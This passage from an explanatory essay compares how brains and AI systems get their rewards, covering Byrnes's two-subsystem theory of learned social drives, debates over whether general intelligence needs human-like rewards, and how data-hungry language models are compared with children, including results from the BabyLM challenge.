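The formula also treats r as given. In chess, the rules of the game determine the result a program receives, but no such rules set the value of a drop of juice to a monkey, so its brain has to work that out. Schultz and colleagues note that this value varies with the animal's internal state and experience. Rats will even press a bar to stimulate certain dopamine pathways electrically, and often prefer this to food and sex, although it supplies nothing their bodies need.

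For needs such as water, a simple theory is that the reward is the reduction of a bodily deficit. Let h be the body's current level of water and h* the level it needs, and measure the deficit as D = (h* − h)². Then

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the reward for drinking is the reduction in the squared distance between an animal's water level and its ideal level. An animal that is four units short and drinks one unit gets a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. If it is only one unit short, the same drink gives a reward of 1 − 0 = 1, and if it is not short at all, 0 − 1 = −1. Psychologists call such accounts drive reduction theories, and they explain why the first glass of water is better than the fifth. But water takes time to reach the blood, and animals find drinking rewarding straight away, so the brain must partly reward the taste and the swallowing, as signs that the deficit is about to shrink.

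In Steven Byrnes's account, the body's state changes the reward function. His chapter *Two subsystems*, from an online series on brain-like AGI (revised January 2026), lists some of what the brain does when the body is undernourished. The brain produces the feeling of hunger, starts to reward getting food, slows growth, lowers fertility and reduces sensitivity to pain.

Curiosity and play don't obviously repair any bodily deficit. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, explains that evolution would reward them because they develop skills for later. A reward for survival or reproduction would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution built in rewards for intermediate steps, including activities that are useless at the time. The steps depend on the species. Human babies attend to faces and voices,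 while beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks.

Curiosity also shows that reward can depend on what happens in the mind. A person who reads the same page twice sees the same words but satisfies much less curiosity the second time. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, as nearly all reward functions in the reinforcement learning literature do. He thinks the human reward function also depends on thoughts, and that social drives are an important example.

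Social drives are the hardest to explain. Genes could plausibly build a detector for sweetness, because sugar's chemistry stays the same across generations, but not one for a colleague's good opinion, since offices and job titles did not exist when the genes evolved. Marblestone recalls that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this problem on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and said he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. In a later interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone says that Byrnes essentially has an answer.

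### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts according to whether they learn from scratch. The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life, but it gradually learns about the world from experience. The *steering subsystem* is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix its circuits, which run innate reactions and generate the rewards and other signals that the learning subsystem learns from.

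Each subsystem has its own senses. The visual cortex learns to recognise almost anything, while a much cruder visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, detects a few fixed patterns. Mice, for example, run from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The genes can connect this reaction to an innate blob detector, but not to neurons in the visual cortex, because which of those neurons come to represent birds depends on what the individual mouse learns.

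That creates a problem for everything people learn later. The cortex may contain neurons that stand for debt, soy sauce or a rival's promotion, but the steering subsystem has no way to tell them apart. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls *thought assessors* link these learned concepts to the steering subsystem. Each assessor belongs to the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. One might predict goosebumps, another crying and another the taste of salt, and there may be hundreds or thousands in all. An especially important one predicts valence, which is roughly how good or bad a thought is overall.

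From moment to moment, the process works like this:

1. The cortex produces a thought, which may be a perception, a memory or a plan such as fetching a warm sweater from upstairs.
2. The thought assessors respond to the pattern of active neurons with their predictions.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about matters such as pain, hunger and temperature. It then triggers any bodily reactions and settles the actual valence of the thought.
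4. A thought with good valence persists and can guide action. One with bad valence gives way to another thought.
5. The signals that the steering subsystem actually produced serve as corrections, so the assessors predict better next time and the cortex learns to produce more rewarding thoughts.

In the sweater example, the person feels no warmer on the stairs. According to Byrnes, they keep climbing because the steering subsystem provisionally accepts the valence assessor's favourable prediction until the sweater is on and its own temperature senses can confirm or correct it. The steering subsystem can also overrule the valence assessor. If an animal has only had bad experiences of a very salty taste, the valence assessor will assign a negative value to the prospect of more. But when the animal's body is short of salt and another assessor predicts salt, the steering subsystem can treat the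 same prospect as good.

### How a fear of spiders spreads

Byrnes applies the idea to spiders in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He supposes that the brainstem contains a crude detector for small things that skitter. The detector will sometimes react to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that sits still. When it reacts, the person flinches and becomes tense and alert.

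At that moment, neurons in the cortex are representing the spider in much more detail, including its shape, its web and perhaps the word "spider". An assessor for the bodily reaction has connections from many such neurons. In the simplest version, it adds up their activity, with xᵢ for the activity of neuron i and wᵢ for the strength of its connection, and adjusts each connection by

Δwᵢ = α(s − p)xᵢ

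where s is the actual reaction, p = Σ wᵢxᵢ is the predicted one and α is the speed of learning. If the reaction was stronger than predicted, the connections from active neurons grow. This is the same kind of error-driven learning as in the juice example, except that the target is a particular bodily reaction instead of future reward.

Later, someone tells the person that there is a spider on their back. The brainstem detector detects nothing, but the sentence activates the spider neurons in the cortex, the assessor predicts the reaction, and the steering subsystem produces it. The person needed no training on that sentence, because the innate reaction has become attached to the concept of a spider, and anything that brings the concept to mind can now trigger it.

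A critic might ask why the person does not also become afraid of the music they were daydreaming about, or of the friend beside them, since much else is going on in the cortex when the spider appears. Byrnes answers that the detector also forces the person's attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream, and that the assessor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. He thinks that attention shifts about ten times a second, so fewer things compete for the association than it seems. This reply is plausible, and without something like it the theory would predict many absurd phobias, but the theory then depends on a precisely timed mechanism that Byrnes only sketches.

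### Abstract desires from crude signals

Marblestone gives the example that he would be embarrassed if Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, heard him describe LeCun's ideas badly on a podcast. His genes contain nothing about podcasts or AI researchers. On Byrnes's theory, they supply some crude signs of friendliness and status, an innate shame reaction, and an assessor that learns to predict that reaction. As a child grows up, the assessor learns which concepts predict shame in the child's own world. For Marblestone, these now include the displeasure of an eminent scientist.

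The theory answers Sutskever's question because the genome has to specify only a rough detector, a reaction and a circuit that learns to predict the reaction. The abstract object of a desire can then be learned from experience. The same process would explain why people with similar genes can be ashamed of very different things.

Byrnes also sketches a circuit for compassion, in which faces, voices and other signs of a human being switch on a signal that effectively means "thinking of a person". For a fraction of a second, this signal turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. An assessor that learned from one's own pleasure and distress then responds to the feelings one attributes to the other person. If the steering subsystem currently classes that person as a friend, their pleasure produces positive valence. If it classes them as an enemy, their pleasure produces negative valence,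 which leads to spite. The effect is stronger when more is at stake in the encounter.

The same circuit could produce a desire for admiration. It responds strongly to eye contact, and people who make eye contact with you are usually thinking about you, so it most often rewards you when they are pleased with you. Deriving two apparently different motives from one mechanism is ingenious, but that is not evidence that brains work this way.

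### The evidence so far

Marblestone gives four main lines of evidence in his Asterisk essay. The first comes from a 2023 paper in Nature by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if genes build many specialised circuits there and a more uniform learning system elsewhere. But those regions also control functions such as breathing and hormone release, which might need many cell types even if none of them were involved in learning.

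Songbirds give better evidence that a brain can calculate rewards from things it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it, although no food or other outside reward follows. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So the reward depends on a learned memory, a comparison and the social setting. The recordings don't show whether the bird learned to make the comparison through anything like a thought assessor.

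The evidence on social drives comes from mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals are reunited. This closely resembles hunger, which suggests that at least one social drive also responds to a deficit. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another hypothalamic circuit that combines the animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Both findings support Byrnes's view of where social drives originate, but they do not explain how such a drive could come to involve something as abstract as a reputation.

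Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. The neurons that Dabney and colleagues studied differ in how much of a single kind of reward they predict, but the fly's seem to carry signals about different things. That is closer to Byrnes's theory, which requires many separate teaching signals, though it requires hundreds or thousands in a person, far more than the 20 or so in a fly.

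### Which parts remain untested

Byrnes is more confident in some parts of his account than in others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he calls the division into two subsystems "rock-solid in my mind", and says the same of innate detectors and the predictors that learn from them. He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention, but describes his circuits for particular social instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says his examples are meant to show the kinds of algorithm researchers should look for, and not to be complete or accurate descriptions.

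Marblestone is enthusiastic about the theory, but he told Patel that it is very speculative and that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be. None of the findings he cites comes from tracking a single assessor in a mammal as it learns to connect a new concept with an innate reaction, and the answer to Sutskever depends on that step. No one has located the "thinking of a person" signal either, though Byrnes guesses that it lies in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. Concepts in the cortex also change as a person learns, and how the assessors would keep up with them for decades is an unsolved problem.

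Some parts of this account are testable. Byrnes suggests finding the innate face detector, tracing the neurons it sends signals to, and studying them one by one. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which he thinks is feasible within years, would make that much easier. His account of admiration also implies that people who are not easily aroused, such as thrill-seekers, should tend to care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do. He says he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

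## Whether general intelligence needs a human-like reward function

Even if Byrnes is right about where human rewards come from, a machine might become just as capable with very different ones. A reward gives an agent a goal and determines which of its early attempts it can learn from, and a reward can be good for one of these purposes and poor for the other.

### Almost any reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that the choice of reward may hardly matter. They hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. In a more extreme example, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To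 collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines or build a corporation.

Richard Sutton, one of the four, had earlier proposed that any goal can be expressed as maximising the total of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes this idea, which is about goals, from the newer one about abilities. Someone could accept Sutton's proposal and still doubt that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would ever learn mathematics.

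Collecting as many pebbles as possible in a world as complicated as ours does seem to require great ability, but it is much less clear whether an agent could learn to do it by trial and error. Silver and colleagues call this a conjecture and offer no guarantee about how much experience it would take. Suppose a reward arrives only after 20 correct choices in a row, each from four options. An agent that guesses blindly will need 4²⁰ attempts on average, or about 1.1 trillion. If each correct choice brought a small reward and the agent could retry each step, it would need at most 80 tries. The best behaviour is the same under both rewards, but an agent could learn it in practice only with the second.

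Silver and colleagues reply that a good agent learns from more than the reward itself. It can learn which situations tend to precede reward, as the monkey did with the light. It can also learn by predicting what it will observe, or by watching other agents. These methods help a great deal once the agent has some reward to trace back or someone competent to watch, but their success in those cases doesn't show that an agent alone on a beach would get far.

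### One number or several

Much of the published criticism is about the single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and that adding these up with fixed weights rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places:

| Place | Food | Safety |
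|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 0 |
| Burrow | 0 | 10 |
| Hedge | 4 | 4 |

If it needs at least 3 each of food and safety, it should choose the hedge. But with a weight of w on food and 1 − w on safety, the field scores 10w, the burrow scores 10(1 − w) and the hedge always scores 4. Either the field or the burrow will score at least 5, so the hedge never scores highest, whatever the weights.

This rules out fixed weights, but a single number can still favour the hedge. If the reward equals the smaller of the two amounts, the hedge gets 4 and the other places get 0. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with absolute priorities, such as preferring any gain in safety, however tiny, to any gain in food. When both quantities vary continuously, no single number can represent that preference exactly, though a very large weight on safety comes close.

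*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a different limit, that rewards based only on the present situation cannot express some tasks. For example, a driver may go left or right at two junctions but must make the same choice at both. Going left twice must be rewarded more than going left then right, so the reward at the second junction must favour left. Going right twice must also be rewarded more than going right then left, so the same reward must favour right. It can't do both unless it takes account of the first choice. These limits constrain how engineers write rewards, but none of them requires a human-like reward.

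Vamplew and colleagues' point about learning matters more here. An agent with separate signals for food and water can learn where the water is while it is hungry and go straight there when it becomes thirsty. An agent that receives only a total has little information to guide it when the importance of water changes. This is a good reason to have several signals, but they could as easily be cost, energy use and accident rates as hunger and thirst. The critics also concede that a single number is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects reward maximisation as a framework for studying intelligence, partly because it had proved powerful only in a limited class of applications. That class has since grown to include training language models to do mathematics and programming.

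### Rewards from the world

Two of the four DeepMind researchers have since become more selective about the kind of reward an agent should learn from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to training in which an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. If the expert rates cake recipes by reading them, the agent can never discover that a recipe the expert dislikes makes a better cake. It can discover this if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call this a *grounded* reward because it measures the action's effects. Their other examples of grounded rewards include exam results, profit, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a material.

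They accept that an agent built around one such signal would make a poor general assistant. In the design they sketch, a separate neural network turns many signals into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's satisfaction would help correct the network. The design uses human pleasure and pain to measure how well the agent is serving someone, and the agent doesn't need to have either.

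Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written and generated another hundred million by working with a proof checker. Its reward was about as remote from human motives as AlphaZero's, but because it started from human proofs, it doesn't show what a reward could do alone. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. If that produced ability across most cognitive tasks, it would be very strong evidence that human-like rewards are unnecessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, since it might have a cause other than the reward.

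### Curiosity and empowerment

An agent that has not yet found any reward needs some other reason to try things. Engineers often supply one by rewarding exploration, for example when the agent reaches states it has rarely visited or predicts badly. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that this kind of artificial curiosity is useful but can change which behaviour is best. In the "noisy TV problem", an agent rewarded for surprise finds a screen of random static. It can never learn to predict the static, so it may keep watching indefinitely.

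*Empowerment* rewards control instead of surprise. It is the information that an agent's actions carry about its future states:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is the agent's next action or series of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If four actions lead reliably to four different places, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of them lead to the same place, it falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In a locked cell where no action changes anything, empowerment is 0. The static adds no empowerment, because the agent's actions don't determine what appears on the screen.

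Control is useful for almost any goal, and some people think that empowerment and curiosity together explain most of what humans learn. One defender of this view, debating Byrnes online, argued that hunger and thirst are too easily satisfied to train much of a brain, whereas the desire for influence is never satisfied. He considered high status a form of empowerment because it gives a person's actions a large effect on what other people do.

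Byrnes agreed that AGI will probably need something like curiosity, at least early in training, but thought that curiosity alone would not direct an agent towards anything in particular. The agent could spend its life studying the colours of pebbles, or running Rule 110 in its head, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that produces endlessly complicated patterns. Byrnes would therefore add an innate drive to pay attention to people, especially their speech. His opponent answered that infants hear so much speech that any good learner would come to model it, and that empowerment, properly defined, concerns control over the outside world.

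Language models support part of that answer, because they learned human language without any drive to listen to people. However, their developers chose to train them on human text, and that choice served the function that Byrnes attributes to the drive.

Byrnes has the better case on revenge. People sometimes sacrifice everything else they want to pursue it, which is hard to explain as a search for control. His opponent accepted that the circuits for anger are innate and that sympathy has some innate basis, but thought most other social motives were learned. The two agreed that a powerful learner could do without both anger and sympathy. Their remaining dispute was mostly about how many human social drives had to evolve separately.

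Empowerment is also hard to compute. With four actions and 20 steps to look ahead, there are again about 1.1 trillion possible action sequences, so any real agent has to approximate empowerment. How well it works then depends on the approximation as much as on the definition.

### Why the best reward may differ from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask which reward a designer should build into an agent. Satinder Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, but this earlier work gives a reason to care a great deal about the choice. Let F(h) be the designer's score for an agent's whole life history, h. The agent doesn't have to learn from F. The best reward function to give it is

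r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is what happens when the agent learns from r, averaged over the environments it might face. Finding r* is the *optimal reward problem*.

Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead, and its designer wants it to eat as many meals as possible. The agent can go left to one meal, or right to a pool of water with three meals beyond it that it can eat only after drinking. If the reward is the number of meals, the agent compares 1 with 0, goes left and eats one meal. If the designer adds a reward of 2 for drinking, the agent goes right and eats three. The designer doesn't care about water, but the extra reward makes up for the agent's short sight. An agent that could look further ahead wouldn't need it.

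Singh and colleagues tested a richer version by simulation. Their agents lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent scored a point for each time step in which it was not hungry, and became hungry again one step after eating. It could not eat while thirsty, and drinking earned no points. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, of which this was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
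|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It contains a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on food alone had some penalty of this kind. But if avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the agents focused on drinking and didn't eat often enough. With unlimited time, the same learning method could have discovered the value of water from the food reward, but the agents lived for only 75,000 steps.

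In another experiment, agents got their food from boxes, which were empty for the first 10,000 of the agents' 20,000 steps. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report that the best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box mildly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward played with the boxes while they were empty, and could feed as soon as the food appeared. Agents with a food-based reward still had to learn that they could get food by opening the boxes.

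Like Marblestone, the researchers think that evolution built in curiosity because it is useful later. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place before eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned that it leads to food. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, gives another reason for such indirect rewards: no organism could calculate how each action would affect its reproductive success.

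Engineers face the same choice. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues treat a well-chosen internal reward as a way to compensate for limited computing power. This undermines the idea that any reward will do, but it gives little support to the view that the human one is necessary, because the optimal reward depends on the learner's limits, its likely environments and the designer's goal. An AGI would probably differ from a Stone Age child in all three.

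### Evolution's teaching plan

Marblestone gives the human reward function a larger role. In his interview with Patel, he suggested that AI researchers have neglected the details of what the brain trains itself to do. Researchers like simple loss functions, such as the error in predicting the next token, but evolution may have built many loss functions for different parts of the brain and switched them on at different stages of development. For instance, a baby might be drawn to faces first and start to care about imitating speech later. The genome would then contain something like a teaching plan, refined over many generations, which could explain how people learn so much from so little data.

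The box experiment is a small example of this idea, since a reward suited to a world of boxes let the agents use their early life to prepare. But *Value Internalization* (2024) shows that lessons learned from temporary rewards may not last. In its simulations, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to pursue goals while a caregiver gave it approval, then unlearned the behaviour when the approval stopped. The proposed remedy is for the agent to build an internal model of the caregiver's rewards and keep using it afterwards.

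Marblestone calls his suggestion a "personal hunch", and he told Patel that it is hard to separate from other explanations. The brain may owe its efficiency to its learning algorithm or its wiring, and neuroscientists don't know enough about either to say how much the rewards contribute. The hunch is also only about how much experience a learner needs, so even if it is right, a machine with simple training signals might still reach human level with far more data. Copying the human signals could be a useful shortcut for engineers, but they would have to find out what those signals are. Singh and colleagues had to search through 54,000 candidates to improve on a reward for a world with two boxes.

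### Agents that choose their own goals

People also take up goals that evolution could never have listed, such as finishing a crossword or learning to juggle. The Harvard psychologist Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that agents could select their own goals by a rule that depends on what they currently know. His main example favours goals that should turn out better than the agent predicts:

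U = V − V̂

V is the reward the agent would really obtain by pursuing a goal, V̂ is its present estimate, and U is the total prediction error it can expect. The formula follows from adding up the errors defined earlier. With no discounting, and the estimates held fixed, the sum is

(r₁ + V̂₂ − V̂₁) + (r₂ + V̂₃ − V̂₂) + …

Each later estimate appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the total reward minus the first estimate is left.

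Suppose solving a puzzle is worth 1. If the agent has an 80% chance of solving it but expects only 30%, U is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. For a puzzle it has mastered, U is 1 − 1 = 0, and for one it knows to be hopeless, U is 0 − 0 = 0. The agent therefore picks a puzzle it can learn to solve and stops picking it once it has learned. Gershman connects this with children's play. Chu and Schulz (2023) attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that a child had to jump. Most four- and five-year-olds asked to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children invited to play were less inclined to save effort.

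An agent that knew its true chance was 80% would correct its estimate, and U would disappear. So the agent has to guess where it will do better than it expects, perhaps from how fast it has been improving. Gershman recognises that the agent must anticipate its errors, but doesn't fully explain how. He also notes that any such agent can be redescribed as an ordinary one with a larger set of states, in which case the rule for choosing goals is itself a fixed reward. An agent that makes its own objectives therefore still needs something built in, but this could be very general, and nothing in Gershman's formula is specific to people.

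### The same learner with different drives

Byrnes thinks engineers could reproduce the brain's learning algorithm and attach almost any drives to it. His example is a developer who rewards her AGI for satisfying its curiosity and for increasing her bank balance. The AGI might learn about physics and people much as a human does, but its goals would be very different. He sees no reason why a system needs a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness to invent a better solar cell.

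Psychopathic people have little sympathy or guilt, yet some of them are intelligent, plan well and succeed in demanding work. They may understand other people's feelings well without being moved by them. This suggests that an individual does not need sympathy or guilt to be generally intelligent.

We can learn little from able psychopaths about a learner with no social drives from birth, because people without sympathy still have most of the other human rewards. They can be curious, want admiration and enjoy winning. Other people also cared for them as children, taught them to speak and passed on knowledge that generations of more sociable people had accumulated. A whole society of psychopaths might never have developed science, although this matters less for a machine, which can read what scientists have already found.

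If social drives were necessary, engineers would have to add them deliberately, because the "behaviorist" rewards they normally use would not supply them.

### Learning with hardly any reward

All these positions assume that a reward drives most of the learning. But language models gain most of their knowledge from a prediction loss, before they receive any reward, partly because prediction provides far more feedback. A test that a model passes or fails supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. An untrained network that assigns equal probability to each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 15.6 bits of uncertainty at each position. A passage of 1,000 tokens can therefore supply up to 15,600 bits, although much of that information is trivial.

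Silver and colleagues object that prediction alone gives no way to choose an action. Training on human text largely solves this problem, because the text records what people did. A network that predicts what a good programmer would type next can program by outputting its predictions. Silver and colleagues concede that, with enough human data, all human abilities might conceivably emerge this way. They add that imitation might not go beyond what people already do, and that it won't serve non-human goals in non-human environments. The limit to what people already do is not a serious objection if a system only has to be human-level. Rewards become more important when developers want a model to find solutions that nobody has written down.

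This is the best evidence that a general learner doesn't need human drives of its own. It is weaker evidence that intelligence can develop without such drives anywhere in its history, because the people who wrote the training text were curious, or wanted to impress, help or defeat one another.

### Aids to learning and facts about one species

Some human rewards serve functions that almost any learner needs, though different mechanisms can serve them too. Other human rewards make sense only for an animal with our body and evolutionary history.

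| Human reward | What it does for a person | What could replace it in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, play and pleasure in progress | Produces useful experience before other rewards arrive | A reward for novelty, control or improvement, or a large body of existing data |
| Interest in faces and voices | Directs early learning towards people and language | The developer's choice of data |
| Approval from parents and teachers | Gives feedback long before the final result | Human ratings or automatic checks |
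| Pain | Teaches avoidance of injury without a fatal mistake | Damage sensors, or practice in simulation |
| Hunger, thirst and sexual desire | Serve the body and reproduction | Nothing, for cognitive tasks |
| Sympathy, guilt and revenge | Regulate life in a group | Nothing that ability is known to require, though safety may be another matter |

It is less clear whether general intelligence needs a desire for status. This desire keeps many people working on difficult problems for years and gives them a reason to learn from those who know more. A machine may not need it if it never gets bored and its developers train it on experts' work.

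## How people learn and how language models learn

Developers have to train a language model on far more of experts' work than any expert has read. People and language models also differ in how they turn what they observe into behaviour, when they learn, and who chooses what they learn from.

### The amount of experience

Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). For recent models even the higher figure is too low. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a model it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of an English word per token, that makes 27 trillion words, and

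27,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 270,000

A child who encountered 100 million words by the age of 13 would need about 3.5 million years to encounter 27 trillion at the same rate. The comparison is rough, since much of the model's training text is computer code or in other languages, and the model learns far more facts from it than any person knows. But studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) indicate that children handle syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after only about 50 million words.

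A common reply is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. By one estimate, the human retina outputs roughly 10 million bits per second. A child who is awake for 14 hours a day has been awake for about 240 million seconds by the age of 13, so one eye has sent about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. Qwen3's training tokens carry at most about 17 bits each, or 6 × 10¹⁴ bits in all. On this count, the child has had about four times as much data as the model. Yann LeCun has used similar arithmetic to argue that text alone will not lead to human-level AI.

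Blind people are a good test of this reply. Children blind from birth get no visual data, but they usually learn to talk at about the same age as other children and can grow up to be lawyers or mathematicians. Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing at 19 months, learned her first finger-spelled words at six, and took a university degree in 1904. She was one exceptional person with an exceptional teacher, and she still had touch, smell and the memory of her first 19 months. But if the number of bits explained why people need so few words, she should have needed far more words than other children, and finger-spelling and braille gave her fewer. Most visual data is also redundant, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Experience of a physical world may well help people learn language, but it doesn't seem to take nearly as much as 10¹⁵ bits.

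### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the fourth round. The main English tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words. The organisers supply a collection of speech to and by children, other conversation, film subtitles, children's stories and simplified encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use their own text instead. A model may go through its text about ten times.

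One of the main tests is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues report a best score of 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for those trained on 100 million. Individual people score roughly 90%, and the pooled judgements of 20 people score 96%.

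The models do much worse, however, on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had heard only simple sentences might conclude that the first "is" moves, and say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Linguists have long cited children's success with such questions as evidence that they are born with some knowledge of grammar. Bazin and colleagues found that small models hardly beat chance at forming questions, whatever text they had learned from. Giving them five times as much text did not help.

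They conclude that models still need "inhuman amounts of data" to score consistently well. They point out that this doesn't prove innate grammar is necessary, since it concerns only the models people have built so far. Wilcox et al. (2025) are more positive about the first round. They argue it showed that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible means.

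Making training data more like a child's has helped language models surprisingly little. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues compare, one kind of model scored the same on BLiMP after 4.3 million words of Wikipedia as after 4.3 million words of conversation with children. Adding images has not helped much either. Choshen and colleagues report that no earlier BabyLM entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. This is weak evidence about sensory experience, because a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for handling an object. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) add in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back. Still, if the main difference between children and language models were the data they learn from, more childlike data should have had a clearer effect.

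Grammar scores were no higher in 2026. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75% by early May. This is below the earlier 86%, probably in part because the first two rounds let entrants repeat the text as often as they liked. In the 10-million-word track, an autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine built the model that led the public leaderboard on 8 September. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's overall score as 42.25, an average over nine very different measures. On a test of everyday physical sense where guessing earns 37.5, ten of the leading entries scored between 36 and 41, so they had learned almost nothing about how objects behave, although they had learned a fair amount of grammar.

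### From observation to behaviour

People and language models both seem to learn by predicting words, though they then use the predictions differently. The probabilities that models assign to words help predict how long people look at each word and how their brains respond. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain also predicts upcoming words.

In pretraining, a language model learns what to write by learning to predict text. When the next letter in the text is "a", training raises the probability of "a", and the same probability determines what the model writes when it runs. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this the magical transmutation of observations into behaviour and argues that nothing in the brain works this way. A person who hears someone speak learns to expect certain sounds, but to produce those sounds they have to send commands to their mouth, and the expectation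 doesn't contain those commands.

According to Byrnes, people copy others because they want to, consciously or not, and that desire ultimately comes from reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model has no such preference and will continue a foolish writer's text just as it would a wise writer's.

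The songbirds described earlier, whose dopamine neurons signal how well their practice matches a memorised song, fit this account well. Human imitation is harder to judge. Children pick up their friends' accents without trying, and Byrnes would explain this by an unconscious drive to fit in. That may be right, but a theory is difficult to refute if its defenders can always appeal to an unconscious motive.

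Byrnes estimates that about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour comes from imitation. He illustrates this with invented but plausible probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on preferences | 1% | 3 |
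| After training with verifiable rewards | 30% | 5 |

The gain in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. Pretraining supplies 156 of 164 bits, or 95%, so even Byrnes's own example falls a little short of 99%. More importantly, bits measure how far training narrowed the possibilities, but a user may care more about the last step, which turned a model that nearly always fails into one that succeeds almost a third of the time. Byrnes allows that his rule of thumb could stop being true if developers greatly expand training with verifiable rewards.

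A child needs some motive to copy adults in order to benefit from their knowledge. Pretraining gives a language model human knowledge without such a motive, so this may be a part of human learning that a machine doesn't need to share.

### Learning that stops and learning that lasts

A person can learn a colleague's name and still remember it months later. A released language model's weights are mostly fixed, so it can keep the name only in its context window or in notes.

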